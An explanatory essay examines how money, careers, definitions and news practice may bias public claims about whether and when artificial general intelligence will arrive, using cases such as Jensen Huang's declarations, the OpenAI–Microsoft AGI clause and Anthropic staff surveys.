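# Sources of bias in public debate over whether artificial general intelligence is achievable

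## What is claimed about AGI and what would count as bias

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase in a 1997 conference paper, and the computer scientist Shane Legg came up with it independently in the early 2000s. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, became the first company to make AGI a business goal in 2010, and that OpenAI adopted the same goal in 2015. People now argue in public over whether anyone can build AGI, by what methods and how soon. In 2026 several prominent people began saying that it had already been achieved.

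Enthusiasts and doubters also explain each other's views by money, career, ideology or careless reporting. Nobody can test these accusations of bias until the word has a fairly narrow meaning. Bias here means an influence that moves what people say, believe or publish in one direction for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, shares or research funding, that could sway a person's judgement, whether or not it does. Either can exist without the other. People who disagree only because they mean different things by "AGI" need not be biased, so the term has to be defined before their disagreement can be attributed to bias.

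### Three definitions and one system

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance at work, and mental ability matters only as far as the work requires it. The definition depends heavily on the word "most" but includes no percentage. It also has no limit on cost and no procedure for deciding when a system qualifies. Taken literally, "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing.

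Forecasters need a definition of AGI that they can score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's answers to a question that defines AGI by performance and cost. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

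Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, applied a much lower bar in March 2026. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that the host set the bar at an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He reasoned that Fridman had said a billion and had not said forever, so an AI agent would pass if it made a small app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, even if it then went out of business. Fridman had introduced his test as the ability to do Huang's own job, but Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

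Huang did not define AGI in his later statements. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, he told analysts that "for many tasks" the industry could say it had already achieved AGI, then immediately called such milestones "kind of senseless". Eleven days later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, pointed out that Huang no longer mentioned the billion-dollar test.

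Astra is a good test case because people have judged it by so many standards. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. But Astra scored lower on two of the other tests whose results OpenAI reported, with 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

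Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. It probably meets Huang's March standard, though Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the billion-dollar company remains "a hypothetical" until somebody's AI builds one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Astra easily meets that standard. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks Astra fails if AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Astra also seems to fall short of the forecasting panel's definition, which requires 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation.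 A score of 41.4% on one benchmark is not conclusive, but it makes that level of ability seem unlikely. Under OpenAI's own charter, the answer depends on how a reader counts "most", and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said only that "for me personally" the field was there.

Even a single test can give very different results depending on how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out while playing. In the spring of 2026 the best models scored below 1% on it, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported the hope that a rapid rise in scores would serve as an early warning. By September Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize cautions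 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Forecast dates also depend on how AGI is defined. Under the panel's demanding definition, the median expert put AGI at 2050. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who use a different definition with four conditions, gave even odds of AGI by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The 2050 date is conditional on most panellists agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the panel's fifty-fifty date to somewhere in the later 2050s, which widens the gap beyond seventeen years. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the definitions, but presenting 2033 and 2050 as a clash between optimists and pessimists overlooks the difference in definitions.

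### Possible, reachable by current methods, or near

"AGI is achievable" can mean that AGI is possible in principle, that current methods will reach it, or that it will arrive by some date. People argue for and against all three claims, often without saying which one they mean.

The most modest claim is that AGI is possible in principle. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the term in the 2000s, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", so there is no reason to expect machines to stop short of it. A few people deny even this. Briggs argues in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that a model is only mathematics, and that no amount of memory and electricity will make code genuinely intelligent.

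In the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the claim about current methods, saying of text-based models, "It is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Claims about dates get the headlines. *Safety vs speed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic stood by his prediction that a model would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027.

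The claim that current methods will produce AGI and the claim that AGI will arrive by a certain date both imply that AGI is possible, but neither implies the other. Current methods might take until 2060, or a method not yet invented might succeed by 2030. The chance of AGI by a given year is therefore the chance that current methods produce it in time, plus the chance that they do not and something else does. A conclusive argument that current methods cannot produce AGI would eliminate only the first chance.

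Commentators regularly confuse whether current methods will produce AGI with when AGI will arrive. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites a survey of AI researchers against predictions that AGI is as little as two years away. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 84% called today's neural-network designs insufficient. Both answers are about methods, so a researcher could give them and still expect a new design to produce AGI within five years. The answers do bear on dates, since a missing idea takes time to find, but they don't show how much time.

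Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, is similarly easy to misreport as believing that AGI is impossible. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that he and his co-authors reject AGI as a concept. They also reject GPT-style language models as the path, arguing that such models' errors grow exponentially with the length of the prediction. But the goal they propose instead, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, is much more ambitious than Fridman's billion-dollar company.

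The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, perhaps the field's most persistent critic, is a harder case because he combines the claims himself. R&D World contrasted his Royal Society lecture with Brockman's forecast of AGI "within the next couple years". Marcus argued that returns from scaling are fading and that language models are "deeply flawed imitators", and concluded that society has bet a trillion dollars on a mistaken belief that AGI is close. This follows only if the companies have nothing but scaling to try, which may be true but is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes a narrower argument. It responds to a *Nature* essay that declared AGI achieved, and argues that such declarations depend on redefining the term. If that is right, AGI is not here, but the question of when it might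 arrive remains open.

Believers make the same mistake in the other direction. Goertzel's point about the human level is no reason to expect AGI this decade. After giving his verdict on text models, Brockman said that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", but models could get much better this year and still have a limit slightly above that level.

### What a speaker's motive can show

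One common reply to Huang addressed his financial motive rather than definitions or methods. TechSpot ran the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and Marcus publicly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly had one. When an analyst on the August call asked how AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's products, Huang said demand would "inflect further".

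Concluding from this that Huang was wrong would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its source. Nvidia gains when people believe in AGI, whether or not AGI exists. The good objections to his September post are that he didn't define AGI and that Astra fails several of the available definitions, and these objections hold regardless of who wrote the post.

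Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, rely more on motive. They write that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it, or the mystique of certain fringe ideologies. That may well explain why the term spread, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, is a striking example. But it doesn't settle whether a system can do most economically valuable work. Readers can check their other complaint, that the term has no precise meaning, without knowing anybody's finances. Motive doesn't refute sceptics' claims either, so Marcus could be right about the failure of pure scaling even though his reputation of more than two decades depends on it.

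Motive does matter when the listener has nothing to go on except the speaker's word. There the rule comes from probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so even odds mean a 50% chance. The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the listener's odds afterwards. The fraction is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if the claim were false.

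An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. A listener starts at even odds on whether AGI is near. An executive would say "AGI is near" 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. The fraction is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so the executive's statement moves the listener to odds of 1.29 to 1, a probability of 56%. A more reserved independent expert would say it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. That fraction is 3, so the expert's statement would move the listener to 75% instead. The executive is more likely than the expert to speak up when AGI is near, but deserves less weight because the executive would probably say so even if it were false.

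An interested party's silence is also evidence. On the same numbers, an executive who does not say that AGI is near lowers the listener's estimate from 50% to 25%, whereas the expert's silence lowers it only to 33%. Repetition adds little because the same incentive is behind each declaration, so Huang's statements of March, August and September should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. The same calculation applies to skeptics. A career critic who would say "AGI is not near" 90% of the time if that were true and 70% of the time if it were false moves the listener from 50% to 44%, a shift as small as the one the executive's claim produces in the other direction.

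Evidence that others can inspect differs from testimony, but interests can still affect it through what a company chooses to publicise. The Tribune's *Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* repeated OpenAI's launch scores for Astra, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That figure is accurate, but so is another figure, 62.7%, which readers of the launch report did not see.

The rule's weakness is its inputs. Nobody has measured how often executives would call AGI near if it were far away, or how often critics would call it far away if it were near. A listener who assumes a bad ratio for people on the other side is assuming the conclusion. The ratios have to come from evidence of how people with different stakes behave.

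### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations of the public debate could hold at once. They do predict different things, which gives some hope of telling them apart.

If interests bias views about AGI, people whose pay or shares depend on it should predict it sooner than equally informed people without that stake, and people whose standing depends on its failure should predict it later. That pattern alone would prove little, because someone who already thinks AGI is close has an excellent reason to join a frontier company (one that develops the most capable models). In that case, the belief led to the stake. A better sign of bias would be a change in a person's views when they join such a company, leave it or sell their shares, with no new evidence about AI to explain the change.

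Checking a claim about AGI means examining its definition, its evidence, and the record and interests of whoever makes it, which takes hours that few people have. If lack of time is the obstacle, an executive's claim that AGI is two years away and a critic's claim that it will never arrive should both go unexamined. If people check one side closely and accept the other without scrutiny, their sympathies are a better explanation than lack of time.

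If news practice distorts the debate, coverage should differ from the spread of expert opinion, for instance by featuring the boldest forecasts far more often than researchers make them. Testing this requires an independent measure of what experts think. Surveys are the obvious choice, but skewed wording or a skewed sample would make the comparison unreliable.

Honest disagreement should persist among people who have no stake in the answer and share the same evidence. It should also persist after they agree on a definition, and come down to cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind, such as whether better text models will keep making the same kinds of error. In the forecasting panel, the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 2050 among experts using the same definition. If careers in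 AI were pulling the experts' dates strongly forward, their median should have been earlier than the superforecasters', but it was slightly later. This is only weak early evidence, because group medians can agree while individuals within each group differ by decades, and superforecasters presumably read what the experts write.

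## Money and careers that depend on AGI being near

Nvidia profits from belief in AGI because it sells the chips. The frontier companies have a more direct interest, since part of what their investors buy is the forecast itself. How much that part is worth depends heavily on the date. Suppose that a company would be worth V if it built AGI, that an investor puts the chance of this at p and expects it in t years, and that the investor wants a yearly return of r for taking the risk. AGI then adds this much to the company's value today:

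p × V / (1 + r)^t

Suppose V is $10 trillion, p is 20% and r is 15%. AGI then adds about $1 trillion to the company's value if it is five years away, and about $250 billion if it is fifteen years away. The investor will pay four times as much for the nearer date, even though they think success is equally likely in both cases. The claim that AGI is possible in principle adds almost nothing. So if money distorts what people say about AGI, it should most distort their predictions of when AGI will arrive. It should also favour the claim that current methods will reach AGI, because the companies own those methods.

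### From a forecast to funding and back

When a company's forecast convinces investors that AGI is more likely or closer than they had thought, the company can sell its shares at a higher price. It spends the money on computing and on staff, whom it pays partly in shares that the forecast has made more attractive. Better models and a bigger payroll make the company more important to governments, which may respond with contracts or helpful rules. By then the founders who predicted AGI soon are rich and prominent, while a founder who told investors to expect it in 2060 has probably gone without funding. The next forecasts that the public hears therefore come mostly from people who expect AGI soon, even if everyone involved is honest.

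Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its initial public offering, which closed in November, raised about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a concurrent private sale. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In early November it received the first $11 billion of a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to press reports collected in The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026).

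Many of the people who talk about AGI in public own shares in AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders were selling 23.6 million shares at $83 each, for a total of nearly $2 billion, or about $280 million per founder on average. Ordinary employees at OpenAI have sold shares too. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese financial report, put the company's latest purchase of shares from current and former staff at about $7 billion, after staff sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. A similar sale at Anthropic earlier this year fell short of the $5–6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some staff expected a better price after the listing. Keeping shares suggests that employees believe in the company's prospects, but it also leaves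 them with more to lose if the public stops believing in those prospects.

Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February (Gulf News, *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*, 2026) and took $10 billion of Anthropic's private sale. When Huang says that AGI has arrived, he is talking about companies that Nvidia both supplies and partly owns.

Anthropic has tried to limit how much these stakes can affect its judgement. According to its share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust can elect a majority of its directors. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

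It is hard to tell how much of the money Anthropic raised depended on a forecast of AGI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that the company's sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. Its valuation of about $1.5 trillion is between 18 and 19 times that figure, and an investor could justify the price by expecting coding tools to keep selling, without any view on AGI. But Anthropic's pitch did include something close to AGI. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

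This autumn provided a rough test of whether claims about AGI help companies raise money. Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, and Brockman came close to saying so, while OpenAI was looking for new investment. According to The Rio Times, earlier reports had put OpenAI's target at about $30 billion and a valuation near $1.4 trillion. By November, reports described a smaller round, perhaps $20 billion in the end, at a lower valuation. That valuation was still 47% above March's, even though technology shares had fallen in the meantime, so the declarations may have helped, but investors did not simply take them at face value.

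Forecasts that AGI is near bring political favour less reliably. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. In his account, this caused trouble for Anthropic. When Amodei would not let the government use the company's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI for a contract instead.

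### The agreement that made AGI a legal event

Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The only published definition of AGI at the time was in OpenAI's charter, and its phrase "most economically valuable work" is a poor basis for deciding who has rights to the technology.

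In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could outperform every professional alive and still not qualify because competitors kept prices low. The definition also put AGI a long way off, since The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Under those terms OpenAI could tell the public that AGI was close without changing what it owed Microsoft.

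In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Until the panel did so, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end with the panel's verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft had some protection, because its rights to models and products now ran to 2032 even if AGI came sooner, and it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. But under the contract alone, a finding that AGI had arrived would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. The panel was a sensible response to that conflict, and few other claims about AGI have faced such a check.

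These terms no longer apply. In February 2026 the companies still said that the definition and the process had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence to 2032 that is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did The Decoder in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

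A wish to escape Microsoft therefore no longer explains OpenAI's current statements. About five months after the clause ended, Brockman said that, in his personal view, the field had reached AGI. A single remark doesn't prove much, particularly since a far stronger model had appeared in the meantime and OpenAI needed investors throughout.

### Taylor's argument and the Fifth Generation project

People were arguing that money makes AGI forecasts too early well before the sums became this large. In a 2019 essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social pressures made "timelines", or forecasts of when AGI will arrive, systematically too early. One pressure is that projects promising quick results attract funding. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It won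 €1.3 billion from the European Union, and Taylor noted that many people already considered it a failure by 2013.

Fear of a rival can have the same effect. Taylor's example was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which the Japanese government launched in 1982 and funded with about $400 million over ten years. It hoped to create AI by running logical deductions on many processors at once. The project caused alarm in the United States. American companies formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Defense Department began a long programme to develop intelligent systems, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. By 1992 the Japanese had built some fast prototype computers, with up to 1,000 processors, but nothing that could be called truly intelligent. Taylor quoted a New York Times report from that year in which some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues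 had perhaps overstated the project's scope and threat to coax more research money out of their own government.

The Americans who gained from the exaggeration had no stake in the Japanese machines, which shows that a builder's competitors can also gain from making AI seem near. Claims that China is about to reach AGI should be checked for the same bias when they come from people seeking American money. The case has weaknesses, because the admissions were anonymous and hedged, and both of Taylor's examples are projects that failed. Finding out whether bold forecasts are usually inflated would also require counting the projects that promised a great deal, raised the money and delivered.

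Taylor also cited the field's treatment of its critics. When Marcus pointed out in 2018 that a leading researcher seemed to have come to share his view of deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, LeCun and others complained that he criticised without offering solutions. Taylor thought this norm sustained forecasts that AGI would arrive soon, because critics were heard only if they proposed another route to it. Readers replied that the people arguing with Marcus were not defending early dates. LeCun had been telling the public for years that truly intelligent machines were very far off. A researcher quoted in the essay also said that Taylor had left out the context, and she added a note to the essay.

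The title also annoyed people. Taylor said that most of those involved were not consciously lying and blamed motivated reasoning instead, and several readers thought it strange to call that a scam.

A more serious objection was that somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure in the other direction. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and feared that hype would cause another. A researcher who said that AGI was remote but that narrower AI would transform industry could get most of the funding and avoid the embarrassment. Taylor agreed that there was pressure towards mainstream opinion, including later dates, and said that it could be modelled along with the other distortions. But she showed only that a push towards early dates exists. The net direction is unknown until somebody estimates how strong each pressure is. Some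 readers who reread the essay years later thought that the enthusiasts of 2019 had been closer to the truth than she was.

### The interests of risk campaigners

One of Taylor's critics pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued that AGI would arrive soon worked for nonprofits, which had no AI to sell. Another reader answered that nonprofits have incentives of their own. Campaigners outside the companies who warn of catastrophe from advanced AI depend on donors, and donors have good reason to put urgent causes first. A charity that expected AGI in 2090 would struggle to compete for donations with one that is treating malaria now. Predicting early dates also brings invitations to brief politicians and appear on television. Universities and think tanks sell advice, and a technology with great promise and great dangers is an ideal subject for it.

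It is unclear how strongly this affects what campaigners say. They have far less money at stake than the companies' founders, and some left well-paid jobs at the companies to do this work. Like company staff, they may also have held their beliefs before they took the job.

AI companies and some of the campaigners who most fiercely oppose them both have an interest in saying that AGI is near. When both say so to a journalist, neither is making a reluctant admission, though it can sound that way. Their agreement is still better evidence than one group saying it twice, because their motives differ. Marcus, who himself wants more work on AI safety, says the campaigners gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped to make them far more powerful than they deserve to be. He could be right about these effects even if every campaigner were sincere and correct about when AGI will arrive.

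### Three explanations for what Anthropic's staff expect

In October 2026, Anthropic published a survey comparing its staff, who have a stake in AI, with US adults, who mostly do not. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the 1,334 staff who took part expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the 10,980 adults surveyed by the polling firm Morning Consult. Both groups were surveyed in August.

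Everyone asked about a Nobel-level discovery was predicting the same event, though such a discovery is not AGI, since a specialised system might make one. In another widely reported result, Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030 and US workers expected 28% of theirs, but these figures are harder to compare because the two groups have different jobs. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, points out that far more ordinary Americans do manual or service work.

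Financial interest is the obvious explanation for the gap between staff and the public. Staff answered about three months before the company went public, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report with the fullest breakdown of the answers, calls the conflict of interest evident. Yet if staff wanted to talk up AI, one would expect them to exaggerate what it can do today, and about a quarter of each group thought a current system could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with only 38% of the public. Staff could still be biased, because exaggeration about 2027 is harder to catch than exaggeration about the present.

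Self-selection could produce the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public without distorting anybody's judgement, if people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work at Anthropic. Among the public, 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery (odds of 0.64), compared with 91% of staff (odds of about 10). For recruitment alone to explain that difference, people who expected such a discovery would have to be about sixteen times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who didn't. But Anthropic doesn't recruit from the general public. If 70% of qualified engineers already expected such a discovery, a ratio of a little over four would be enough.

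Selection could also explain why far fewer staff than US adults said AI would never manage a given task, since people who think a goal is impossible seldom apply to work on it. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults said never, compared with at most 2% of staff.

Anthropic favours the explanation that its staff are better informed. They have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release, and the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. Familiarity does seem to raise expectations. The survey asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and 28% of Americans who had never used AI thought it would manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56% of those who used it regularly at work and 96% of Anthropic staff. Regular use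 is therefore associated with less than half of the 68-point gap between Americans who had never used AI and Anthropic staff.

Doing technical work makes less difference than one might guess. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work. The regular AI users among them expected 40%, still far below 75%.

A separate Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, the company's AI model, found a similar pattern. Users who delegated more of their work to Claude expected it to take on a larger share over the next year, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. Staff shareholdings can't explain this pattern among customers. But people who expect a lot from AI presumably also give it more to do, so the delegation may result from the belief.

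TecnoAndroid argues that if inside access explained the gap, staff and the public should also disagree about what AI can do now. This is a fair point against part of the inside-access explanation, but staff who have seen several models developed may have learned mainly how fast they improve. Public opinion can also change with events. In September, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 44% of the 7,613 adults surveyed by Morning Consult expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

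Conformity may also influence what staff expect. Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May that AI working with people could make a Nobel-worthy discovery within twelve months, so staff who expected one by 2030 were more cautious than one of their leaders. The gap also extends beyond Anthropic. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts far more positive than the public about what AI would do, including for jobs. Anthropic shares can't explain that difference, though experts have also chosen their field and built careers in it.

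Anthropic is well placed to collect the data that would separate these explanations. It could survey recruits in the week they accept a job and again every year. If 90% already expect a Nobel-level discovery when they arrive, self-selection explains most of the gap. If the figure climbs from 60% after they join, something about working there is responsible. The stock market listing could help show whether money is the cause, because some staff will sell their shares and others will keep them, while both groups continue to use the same models. A fall in expectations among the sellers would suggest that financial interest had influenced them. Anthropic would need to survey them before the sale as well, because people with doubts are more likely to sell. To test the effect of inside information, it could choose outside researchers by lottery and give them unreleased models for several months,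 but no shares. If their forecasts rose towards the staff's, better information would be the likely explanation.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx thinks AI companies benefit from saying their products might kill everyone, even though such warnings appear to go against their interests. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue AI agents and predictions of disaster bring press coverage and impress potential investors. The essay appeared in September, days after Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

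In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to critics of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which separates several versions of the charge. One version is that the warnings advertise the product, since an AI capable of wiping out humanity must also be capable of office work. Another is that they are meant to distract the public from plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that companies want governments to trust only a few large firms with such a dangerous technology and ban everyone else. Allies of the Trump administration have made much the same accusation against Anthropic, according to Mediafax. The advertising version bears most directly on AGI, because it treats the warnings as claims about what AI can do.

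Alexander thinks any such plot would be "incredibly dumb", and some evidence suggests that the warnings make poor advertising. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the companies as panicking over how much the public dislikes AI. Altman had cited safety concerns as his reason for keeping OpenAI off the stock market in 2026.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, since it was written for investors. Anthropic warned them that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot", apparently to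 make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

The State of AI, a trade website, adds that Anthropic could discuss the danger in interviews at little risk and set itself apart from competitors by doing so, whereas statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. The warnings may well help Anthropic's reputation and its recruitment of people who care about safety. But the company toned them down in its prospectus, which would be odd if its executives had thought that fear of extinction sold shares.

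Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or higher. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton is not a perfect example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn the public. The third winner, LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is evidence against the idea that a stake in AI automatically produces alarm.

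The agreement of outside experts is a fairly strong argument about AI's danger, but a much weaker one about its feasibility. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity must think that extremely capable AI is possible, but may not expect it until 2080. The experts' agreement therefore supports the claim that AGI is possible, which was never worth much to investors, but is almost no evidence about when it will arrive.

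Alexander also says that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest campaigners on the subject. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he worried about an arms race between developers. Shares that did not exist in 2013 can't be the reason Amodei took AGI seriously that year. But the prediction he defended at Davos is more recent, and by then he headed a company that was about to raise a great deal of money. His early views don't show whether that position changed when he expected AGI to arrive.

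The most striking evidence comes from people who risked or gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. By the odds rule, their statements deserve extra weight, because hardly anyone risks $2 million for a story they don't believe. At least in Coxon's case, this applies to claims about how soon AGI will arrive as well as how dangerous it is, because he warned that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Such a sacrifice is excellent evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

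Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that these people invented the danger to sell shares. They could still be biased, because selection can make a group wrong even when every member is honest. Ten founders might each estimate the date of AGI without prejudice, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of five years. If investors back whichever founder gives the earliest date, that founder's estimate will on average be nearly eight years too early, even though the founder held the belief before there was a company and might give up a fortune for it. The same effect applies to employees who resign in protest, because the company's reputation for expecting AGI soon influenced who joined. Researchers who never applied for such a job are a better check on the dates, as long as they don't depend on the companies in some other way.

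## Industry ties among the researchers who check the claims

A university researcher who has never worked for a frontier company can still depend on one. The company may fund a grant, give a professor a part-time second post, lend computing power that few universities can afford, or offer early access to a model and later withdraw it. The researcher or their students may also hope to work there. A company has often paid out a grant by the time the results appear, whereas continued access and a future job may depend on what the researcher publishes next. Those two ties therefore deserve the most suspicion, and disclosure statements don't list the jobs researchers hope to get.

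Industry funding can bias a field without any researcher being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers are evenly split on whether current methods will reach AGI. A company funds 40 of the believers and 10 of the doubters, and each funded researcher publishes two papers in the time an unfunded one publishes one. The believers then write 90 of the 150 papers. A reader would see a 60–40 majority for current methods, although the researchers are still evenly split.

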